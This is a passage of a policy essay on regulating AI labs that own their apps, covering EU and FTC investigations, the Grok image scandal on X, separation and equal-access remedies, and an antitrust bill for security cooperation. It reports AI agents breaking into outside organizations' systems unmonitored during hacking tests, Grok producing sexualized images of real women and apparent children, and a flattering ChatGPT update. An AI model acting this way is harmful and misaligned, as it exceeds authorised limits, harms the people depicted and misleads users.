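It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated the search function from the chat function. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI would probably have to consider the effect on users' mental well-being before it released something like the flattering GPT-4o update. If it doesn't, the duties might not cover the chat function, which is the most important part of the app.

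These duties come from ChatGPT's size as well as from who owns it. An independent developer whose search app reached 45 million Europeans would have them too. OpenAI's API doesn't trigger them, even if the thousands of apps that use it have more European users in total than ChatGPT does. OpenAI took on these duties by building one huge app, and would have avoided them if it had supplied many small apps instead.

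### The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission is preparing its first formal investigations of frontier labs under the AI Act, over intrusions into outside organizations' systems during hacking tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission was already in talks with both companies by August 1, the day before its enforcement powers took effect, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

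Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays Euronews' finding that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

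By December 4, Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if the cases open in December, more than four months will have passed since both companies disclosed the intrusions.

The main legal difficulty is a research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests. Stanciuc reports the opposing argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would be a weaker defense for any model the lab was already selling at the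 time of the intrusion.

If the European Commission does have jurisdiction, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do the work, and request access through an API or to the source code, as its rules from July 2026 describe. An evaluation could help establish how the models behaved, but the Commission would need the labs' records to learn why nobody was monitoring the models.

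The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For the first nine months of 2026 alone, 3% of Anthropic's revenue is about $1 billion. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would take in about $40 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion.

Integration plays a limited part in these cases. The duties at issue apply to companies that develop models, so a lab with no apps could face the same charges, though its maximum fine would be lower. OpenAI's maximum would be nearer $600 million without the half of its revenue that comes from consumers, unless it replaced some of that revenue by selling to other companies that make apps.

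### Grok on X

The most revealing case so far involved xAI, which owned the Grok model and chatbot and, since March 2025, the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photos that other people had posted, and it often produced pictures of the women in underwear or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

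| Authority | Formal steps in 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| India's technology ministry | January 2: gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | Internet and technology law |
| European Commission | January 8: ordered X to keep documents; January 26: opened an investigation | Digital Services Act |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | January 10–11: blocked Grok temporarily | National internet rules |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | January 12: opened an investigation of X | Online Safety Act |
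| California's attorney general | January 14: opened an investigation; January 16: ordered xAI to stop | State law, including on sexual deepfakes |
| Paris prosecutors | February 3: searched X's French offices | Criminal law |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | February 3: opened investigations of X and xAI | Data protection law |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | February 17: opened an inquiry into X | Data protection law |

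If xAI had sold only access to a model, few of these authorities would have had such an obvious case against it. The responsible group was also easy to identify, because it couldn't blame an independent app for removing a filter or an independent social network for spreading the pictures.

The group could also have fixed the problem quickly, but it acted slowly. On January 9, X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the pictures, but the pictures were no less harmful. On January 14, it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. At the estimated rate, Grok produced about 270,000 more sexualized images for each day of delay.

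So many authorities acted in the same two weeks that nobody can say which of them persuaded X to change course. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia had the most immediate effect, and both countries restored access within about three weeks. Investigations took longer to begin, and by mid-February none of the authorities in the table had fined X or xAI over the images. The main benefit of having many applicable laws was probably the combined pressure. A single regulator with exclusive power over Grok might have acted faster than the average authority in the table, but it might also have been slower than all of them.

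Shared ownership of Grok and the social network removed a check that might have worked sooner. An independent network could have suspended Grok's account, as networks do with other abusive accounts, without waiting for xAI to retrain or filter the model. It might have left the account up because the pictures attracted attention and users, but it would have had its own legal risk and advertisers to consider.

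Grok's link to X also exposed the harm. Grok posted many of its pictures publicly on X, so campaigners could sample and count them, which they couldn't do for images that people made privately in its standalone app. In Britain, Grok also faced more regulation within X than in the standalone app. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but it said in February that the Online Safety Act's treatment of chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the standalone service.

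The EU responded with a ban in the Omnibus, which prohibits companies from selling or providing AI systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers other systems if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them this way and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas. The law doesn't mention Grok, but the timing strongly suggests a connection.

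Under the explanatory notes to the ban, a lab that owns the app is expected to do more. If a provider keeps control of an AI system through a platform or website, its safeguards might include tracking and reporting misuse, which a company can't do if it releases a model for anyone to download. Breaking one of the AI Act's bans can bring a fine of up to 7% of worldwide sales, more than twice the limit for most other violations.

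### The FTC's demands

In the United States, the FTC has used its general consumer protection powers to investigate the labs. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

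The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry, so it doesn't need a law about AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If OpenAI had told ChatGPT's consumers that it tested its models securely, the breach could be evidence that it misled them, even though Hugging Face wasn't one of those consumers. A lab that advertises to the public tends to make more such claims, which gives the FTC more to examine.

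The FTC can act against a lab that doesn't sell to the public, because it also protects businesses from deception. It subpoenaed Anthropic, which depends much less on consumers than OpenAI does. But popular consumer apps do attract its attention. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, to explain how their companion chatbots affected children.

A first violation often leads to no fine. Instead, the FTC obtains an order restricting the company's conduct, typically for 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 order. For a lab, the order might matter more than a fine. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

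This leverage helps safety only if the agency asks for the right changes. Consumer protection law deals mainly with harm to customers, so it fits misleading safety claims and manipulative chatbots better than attacks on hospitals that never used the product. The terms "unfair" and "deceptive" are also broad enough for an agency to press a lab about things that have little to do with safety.

### Switching off a product that a billion people use

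A regulator's strongest sanction is to take a product off the market, but the threat deters a lab only if the lab believes the regulator would act on it. ChatGPT has so many users that a regulator might hesitate to withdraw it even after finding a serious fault.

Whether a regulator should suspend an app depends on whether its users can switch to another one, not just on how many users it has. Suppose an app gives each user 5 dollars of value a week and does 8 dollars of harm per user. Suspending it makes sense whether it has a thousand users or a billion. But a thousand people can switch to another app the same day and might lose only 1 dollar of value each, so the regulator should suspend their app if it does more than 1 dollar of harm per user. If everyone left ChatGPT at once, the other labs probably wouldn't have enough computing power for them all. Many would lose the full 5 dollars,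 so the regulator would tolerate up to five times as much harm per user, and OpenAI can work this out too.

A regulator faces the same problem without vertical integration if thousands of third-party apps depend on the model it wants withdrawn. With a lab's own app, the regulator can at least suspend some parts separately, such as image editing, new accounts or access for children. Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, blocked Grok without blocking X.

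Governments have gotten AI products suspended within months of their release. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy information and age checks. The US directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after their release. Few customers could have come to depend on them by then, and older Claude models were still available.

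Both cases suggest that a threat to suspend a product is most credible soon after launch. But many faults appear only after months of use, when businesses have built their work around the product. A regulator can preserve some of its power by making sure users have a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model that the lab keeps ready to run.

The AI Office can also charge an integrated lab a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide sales for each day it fails to comply with an order about an app. For a company with sales of $40 billion a year, the maximum is about $5.5 million a day. If the EU supplied a fifth of those sales, a suspension there would cost the company about $22 million a day. The penalty would cost only a quarter as much, but people could keep using the app.

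## What separation, equal-access and shared-monitoring rules would do

A regulator that can't credibly threaten to switch off a lab's app can still change the terms on which the lab owns it. The strictest option is structural separation, which bars one firm from owning both the model and the app. Functional separation lets one firm own both but requires it to run them with separate management and systems and to offer outside customers equal terms. An equal-access rule requires only the equal terms. Shared monitoring leaves the business as it is and lets companies warn each other about suspected misuse.

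| Remedy | Misuse monitoring | Incident response | Audit | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Lab loses the app's account and payment data | Two companies must coordinate repairs, but the app's owner can refuse a bad update | App's owner can admit auditors even if the lab won't | Lab has no app to favor, but the double markup may return |
| Functional separation | Lab can still combine signals if a joint safety team sees both sides | One owner can still order a repair | Formal dealings between divisions leave records | Lab still gains by favoring its app, but finds it harder |
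| Equal access | Little change, unless the lab hesitates to block a rival app | Little change | Regular comparisons of the app and the API | Keeps the savings from integration if regulators can detect worse service |
| Shared monitoring | Can link one attacker's requests to several companies | Earlier warnings | Little change | Gives competitors a reason to talk, which could lead to collusion |

### Barring labs from owning apps

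Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argued for structural separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She wrote about companies such as Amazon, which sells its own goods in the marketplace it runs. Amazon can show its own products first and study other sellers' data to decide what to copy. US law has often dealt with such conflicts by banning the combination. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced, because a railroad with its own coal mine had a reason to overcharge or delay a competing mine.

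Khan prefers separation to fair-treatment rules partly because unfair treatment is hard to detect. The argument is strong in AI, where even months of paired tests may not reveal why a lab serves its own app better. A ban on owning apps removes the lab's motive to favor its own, so nobody has to prove what the lab intended.

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply similar reasoning to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, from chips to applications, and argue that concentration in some layers lets companies gain power over the others. Their remedies, drawn from the law of networks and utilities, include separating the layers and requiring companies to serve customers on equal terms. A full separation would affect Google most, since it operates in every layer. Anthropic would have to give up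 Claude Code and its other apps.

Separation would bring back the double markup if the lab had little competition. Prices would rise and use would fall, as in the earlier example. The drop in use would partly be a benefit if some of that use was harmful.

The lab's loss of information about users could matter more. If OpenAI had to sell ChatGPT, the new owner would hold the account, payment and device details, and OpenAI would have to rely on whatever user identifiers the new owner sent. But the new owner could also turn away suspicious users whom OpenAI would have kept, or refuse an update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter users in April 2025.

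It is also hard to say where a model ends and an app begins. Labs' APIs can already search the web and run code. If the law treats those features as part of the model, a lab could keep adding more until it was effectively selling an app. Treating them as an app would take away tools that independent developers rely on. A regulator would have to keep revising the boundary, which weakens the argument that separation is simpler to enforce than fair treatment.

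Companies may also find ways around a separation rule's definition of ownership. In 1909, the Supreme Court ruled that railroads could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares they owned. A modern rule would have to specify whether Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic counts as ownership. Besanson considers structural separation a last resort, because it eliminates the savings from running both businesses together.

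### Openreach and a divided lab

Britain tried functional separation on BT, the former state telephone monopoly. BT owned the lines into nearly every British home, and competing broadband companies had to rent them and complained that BT's own retail business got better service. In 2005, when the regulator, Ofcom, was ready to refer BT for an investigation that could have led to a breakup, BT offered legally binding promises instead.

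BT moved its local lines and the engineers who maintained them into a new division, Openreach, which opened in January 2006. Openreach had to sell the same products to BT's retail business and to competitors, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems. This principle was called equivalence of inputs. Openreach managers' bonuses depended on the division's results, and they were not allowed to pass competitors' confidential information to the rest of BT. A board with a majority of independent members checked that BT kept its promises.

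Competitors took over lines much faster after that. They had their own equipment on about 200,000 lines in January 2006 and on 2 million in April 2007. Openreach wasn't the only cause, because Ofcom had also pushed down the rental price. In *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), the economists Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found that competitors' entry made broadband faster but, once the market had matured, did little to increase the number of households that had it.

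BT still owned Openreach and could gain by treating competitors badly. In 2013 and 2014, Openreach misused its contract terms to reduce the compensation it owed other companies for installing business lines late. Ofcom fined BT £42 million in 2017, and BT agreed to repay the companies an estimated £300 million. Ofcom also concluded in 2016 that BT had too much influence over Openreach's investment decisions. BT then agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, though BT still owns it.

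A lab could separate its model and app divisions in a similar way. The model division would sell to the app division and to rival apps through the same API at the same prices, and release new models to all of them on the same day. At Anthropic, for example, the people who build Claude Code would have no access to data on how Cursor's customers use Claude.

A joint safety team would be the exception, because it would see misuse signals from both sides and could block users on either. In the earlier scoring system, which raises an alarm at 2, an attacker who sends 12 suspicious questions through the lab's app and 12 through a rival's scores 1.2 in each. If the safety team can tell that both accounts belong to one person, it adds the scores to get 2.4 and investigates. It can then tell the app division to close the account without revealing anything about the rival's business. The team could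 also order an emergency rollback for every app at once.

Equal treatment is harder to define for a model than for a telephone line, which does the same job for years. Labs replace their models every few months and train them partly on feedback from their own apps. If ratings from ChatGPT users shape the next GPT, the model will probably suit ChatGPT best, even if every app receives it on the same day. OpenAI could offer to train on other apps' feedback too, but those apps' developers might not want to share that data with a competitor.

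### Three duties to rival apps

Besanson would leave the lab in one piece and impose three duties. (A fourth applies to models that only approved customers can use.)

The first rule, service parity, bars a lab from giving its own app materially better service than it gives similar API customers. The lab must publish response times, error rates and usage limits, which auditors check with matched pairs of requests.

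Transparent routing applies when a lab's software decides which tool handles a request. The lab must record the available tools, the one it chose, and any commercial relationship that affected the list. It may not systematically choose its own tool when another company's is objectively better. In Besanson's model, a lab favors itself more when outsiders have trouble seeing the choice, so the record should reduce the bias. If the duty also covered the choice between models, SpaceX would have to record when Cursor picked Grok over Claude. Investigators could also use the record to find out which model had deleted a user's files. Deciding which model was objectively better would be much harder, because that can vary by task.

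Finally, the lab must offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It can still set prices strategically, but can't charge a rival app more than a similar customer that doesn't compete with the lab, or punish customers for also using other labs. Under this duty, Anthropic would have had to justify cutting off Windsurf while still supplying similar apps.

The duties need to last, because a lab may treat developers well only until they depend on it. Besanson calls this strategy "open early, closed late". If switching to another lab would cost a developer $1 million, the lab can make its service worth almost $1 million less to the developer before the developer leaves.

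Besanson would impose the duties only where other companies depend heavily on the lab, the lab competes with them in several product categories, switching is difficult, and evidence shows discrimination, such as a measured service gap above 0.1. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four tests, but the gaps used to reach that conclusion were calculated rather than measured, and they don't follow from the paper's own formula. Besanson also suggests tolerating gaps of 0.10 to 0.15, since strict equality could discourage labs from investing. A tolerance of 0.10 would allow any gap that the formula can predict for Google.

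### Sports channels and the rules that opened them

US cable television offers better evidence about equal access. Some cable companies own regional sports channels, which show local teams' games, and competing distributors want to carry those channels too. A 1992 law generally required cable companies that owned channels to license them to competitors on non-discriminatory terms.

Gregory Crawford, Robin Lee, Michael Whinston and Ali Yurukoglu studied these channels in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (2018). They used data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate what viewers would pay for each channel and how channels and distributors bargained over fees. Then they simulated what would happen if a distributor and a channel merged or split up.

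With an effective access rule, the average merger reduced cable prices by 1.2%, or 67 cents per subscriber per month, because it removed some of the double markup. Distributors also carried the channel 9.4% more widely. The total gain was about 43 cents per household per month. Without the rule, some owners could profit by withholding the channel from competitors or charging them more. This offset part of the gain, and the risk was greatest where the owner already served much of the region.

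The study supports equal access over structural separation, since access rules can prevent much of the harm to rivals while keeping the savings from integration. It supports this less strongly for AI, because a distributor knows at once if it has lost a channel, but an app's developer may not notice slightly worse answers. Crawford and colleagues also had no reason to account for harm to outsiders, since wider viewing of baseball causes none.

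Owners also exploited a gap in the rule, which covered only channels delivered by satellite. Comcast sent its Philadelphia sports channel to distributors over the ground and refused to sell it to satellite television companies. The US communications regulator later estimated that the share of Philadelphia households with satellite television was about 40% lower as a result. It moved to close the gap in 2010, more than a decade after the channel launched.

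Besanson's exception for abuse prevention could become a similar gap. A lab might add a two-second security check to requests from rival apps but not from its own, and say, perhaps truthfully, that it knows less about rival apps' users. A coding agent that makes 300 requests during a task would then take ten minutes longer in the rival app, and many users would switch to the lab's app.

A regulator could have the lab run the check on a random tenth of the requests from its own app. If the check catches as many attackers per million requests there as in rival apps, the lab has little reason to exempt its own app. If it catches far more in rival apps, the delay to their requests is easier to defend, although the lab should still offer a faster route to developers who verify their users.

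If the exception to the equal-access rule is too narrow, a lab that expects a discrimination complaint may wait too long to cut off a rival app that many criminals use. The rule could let labs suspend any app immediately in an emergency and explain the decision to the regulator within a few days.

### Exchanging misuse signals

None of these remedies catches the attacker who splits 60 questions among four labs and scores only 1.5 with each. Each lab could send a clearing house a code for the user, the type of suspected misuse, the score and the date. The clearing house would add up the scores for matching codes, which here total 6, and alert all four labs, which would check their own records. No lab would see another's prompts, prices or number of customers. Businesses that keep their own logs could take part by releasing only the scores.

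If labs all used the same public formula to turn email addresses into codes, anyone with a list of addresses could generate the same codes and look for matches. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection avoids this by letting companies find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. Attackers can still use a different email address with each lab. Payment cards and devices are harder to change, but for third-party apps only the developers have that information, so the developers would have to join as well.

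Pooling scores also creates false alarms. An honest security consultant who sends five questions to each of four labs reaches a combined score of 2. An alert should therefore lead to a review before anyone closes an account. Users also need a way to appeal, since one lab's mistake could otherwise lock them out of every major model.

Labs already share some information about distillation attacks, in which attackers spread their requests widely. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) says Chinese labs used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach.

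### The Banks–Schiff bill

Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, which bans many agreements between them. On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced a bill to protect AI companies that cooperate on security. Members of both parties introduced a House version the same day. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill.

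The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. The first lets companies exchange information or assistance on certain AI security risks. These include theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that evades human control. The exemption isn't limited to labs, so independent app developers and outside researchers could take part. It would probably cover the attack on the hospital, but not ordinary fraud or a model that flatters its users.

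The second exemption goes further and lets companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. They must first send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They don't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. An earlier proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected exchanges of information for coordinating such delays or limits, while the July bill expressly protects the agreements.

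Both exemptions apply only if security is the companies' exclusive purpose. The bill counts a purpose as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of it is for anything else. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they more likely than not met this condition. Recipients of shared information must also have reasonable controls on its use for other purposes. An integrated lab could do this by giving the information to a safety team and keeping it from the people who build its apps.

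The bill has some weak points:

- It states that companies may not fix prices, divide up markets, boycott anyone or exchange price and cost information. But this list applies only to the exemption for sharing information, not to the one for delays.
- The ban on boycotts could cause trouble for shared monitoring. Labs could tell each other about a suspicious user, but an agreement that they will all block that user might count as a boycott, unless they notify the Justice Department and rely on the second exemption.
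- The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, so an app developer might never learn why several labs withheld a model at once.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement. The exemption would not apply if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall.

### Collusion and the Buist lawsuit

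Critics say that an antitrust exemption would protect the largest labs from competition. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Gomez competes with the big labs, but such a cartel would also hurt companies like his. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

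Vertical integration increases the danger that a safety agreement between labs will shut out competitors. Suppose three labs agree not to offer API access to models that can find security flaws, while each uses its own such model in its own code scanner. The developer of an independent scanner could normally switch labs if one refused access, but here all three refuse. The labs may sincerely fear criminal misuse and still profit from the agreement. An agreement aimed only at safety would restrict the labs' own products where they pose the same risk, or give access to independent scanners that meet the same security standards.

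A lawsuit is already testing how antitrust law applies to a coordinated slowdown. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, publicly agreed that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four paying subscribers sued all four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

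The case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order against the slowdown. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It contains no leaked documents and doesn't call the safety concerns fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a government waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both statements as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

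The plaintiffs still have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement and that the agreement harmed them. Four executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything. The price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic later in September would also be unusual for a cartel, although companies could agree to slow their most advanced models and still compete on price.

The Banks–Schiff bill would not have helped the companies much, even if it had been law. If there was an agreement, as the plaintiffs claim, the companies would have needed to notify the Justice Department before carrying it out, and Amodei's essay is not such a notice. They would also have had to prove that security was their only purpose.

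Labs may not need a new law to exchange misuse signals. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, doesn't expect to need a waiver and points out that airlines already share safety information. The Obama administration also told companies they could share information to defend against cyberattacks. The lawyer Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But an article in Just Security argues that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation, and that the bill is modeled on a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

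Congress could remove that uncertainty by passing the exemption for sharing information without the one for coordinated delays. Labs don't need to agree on when to release their next models for a clearing house to find that four accounts may belong to the same attacker.
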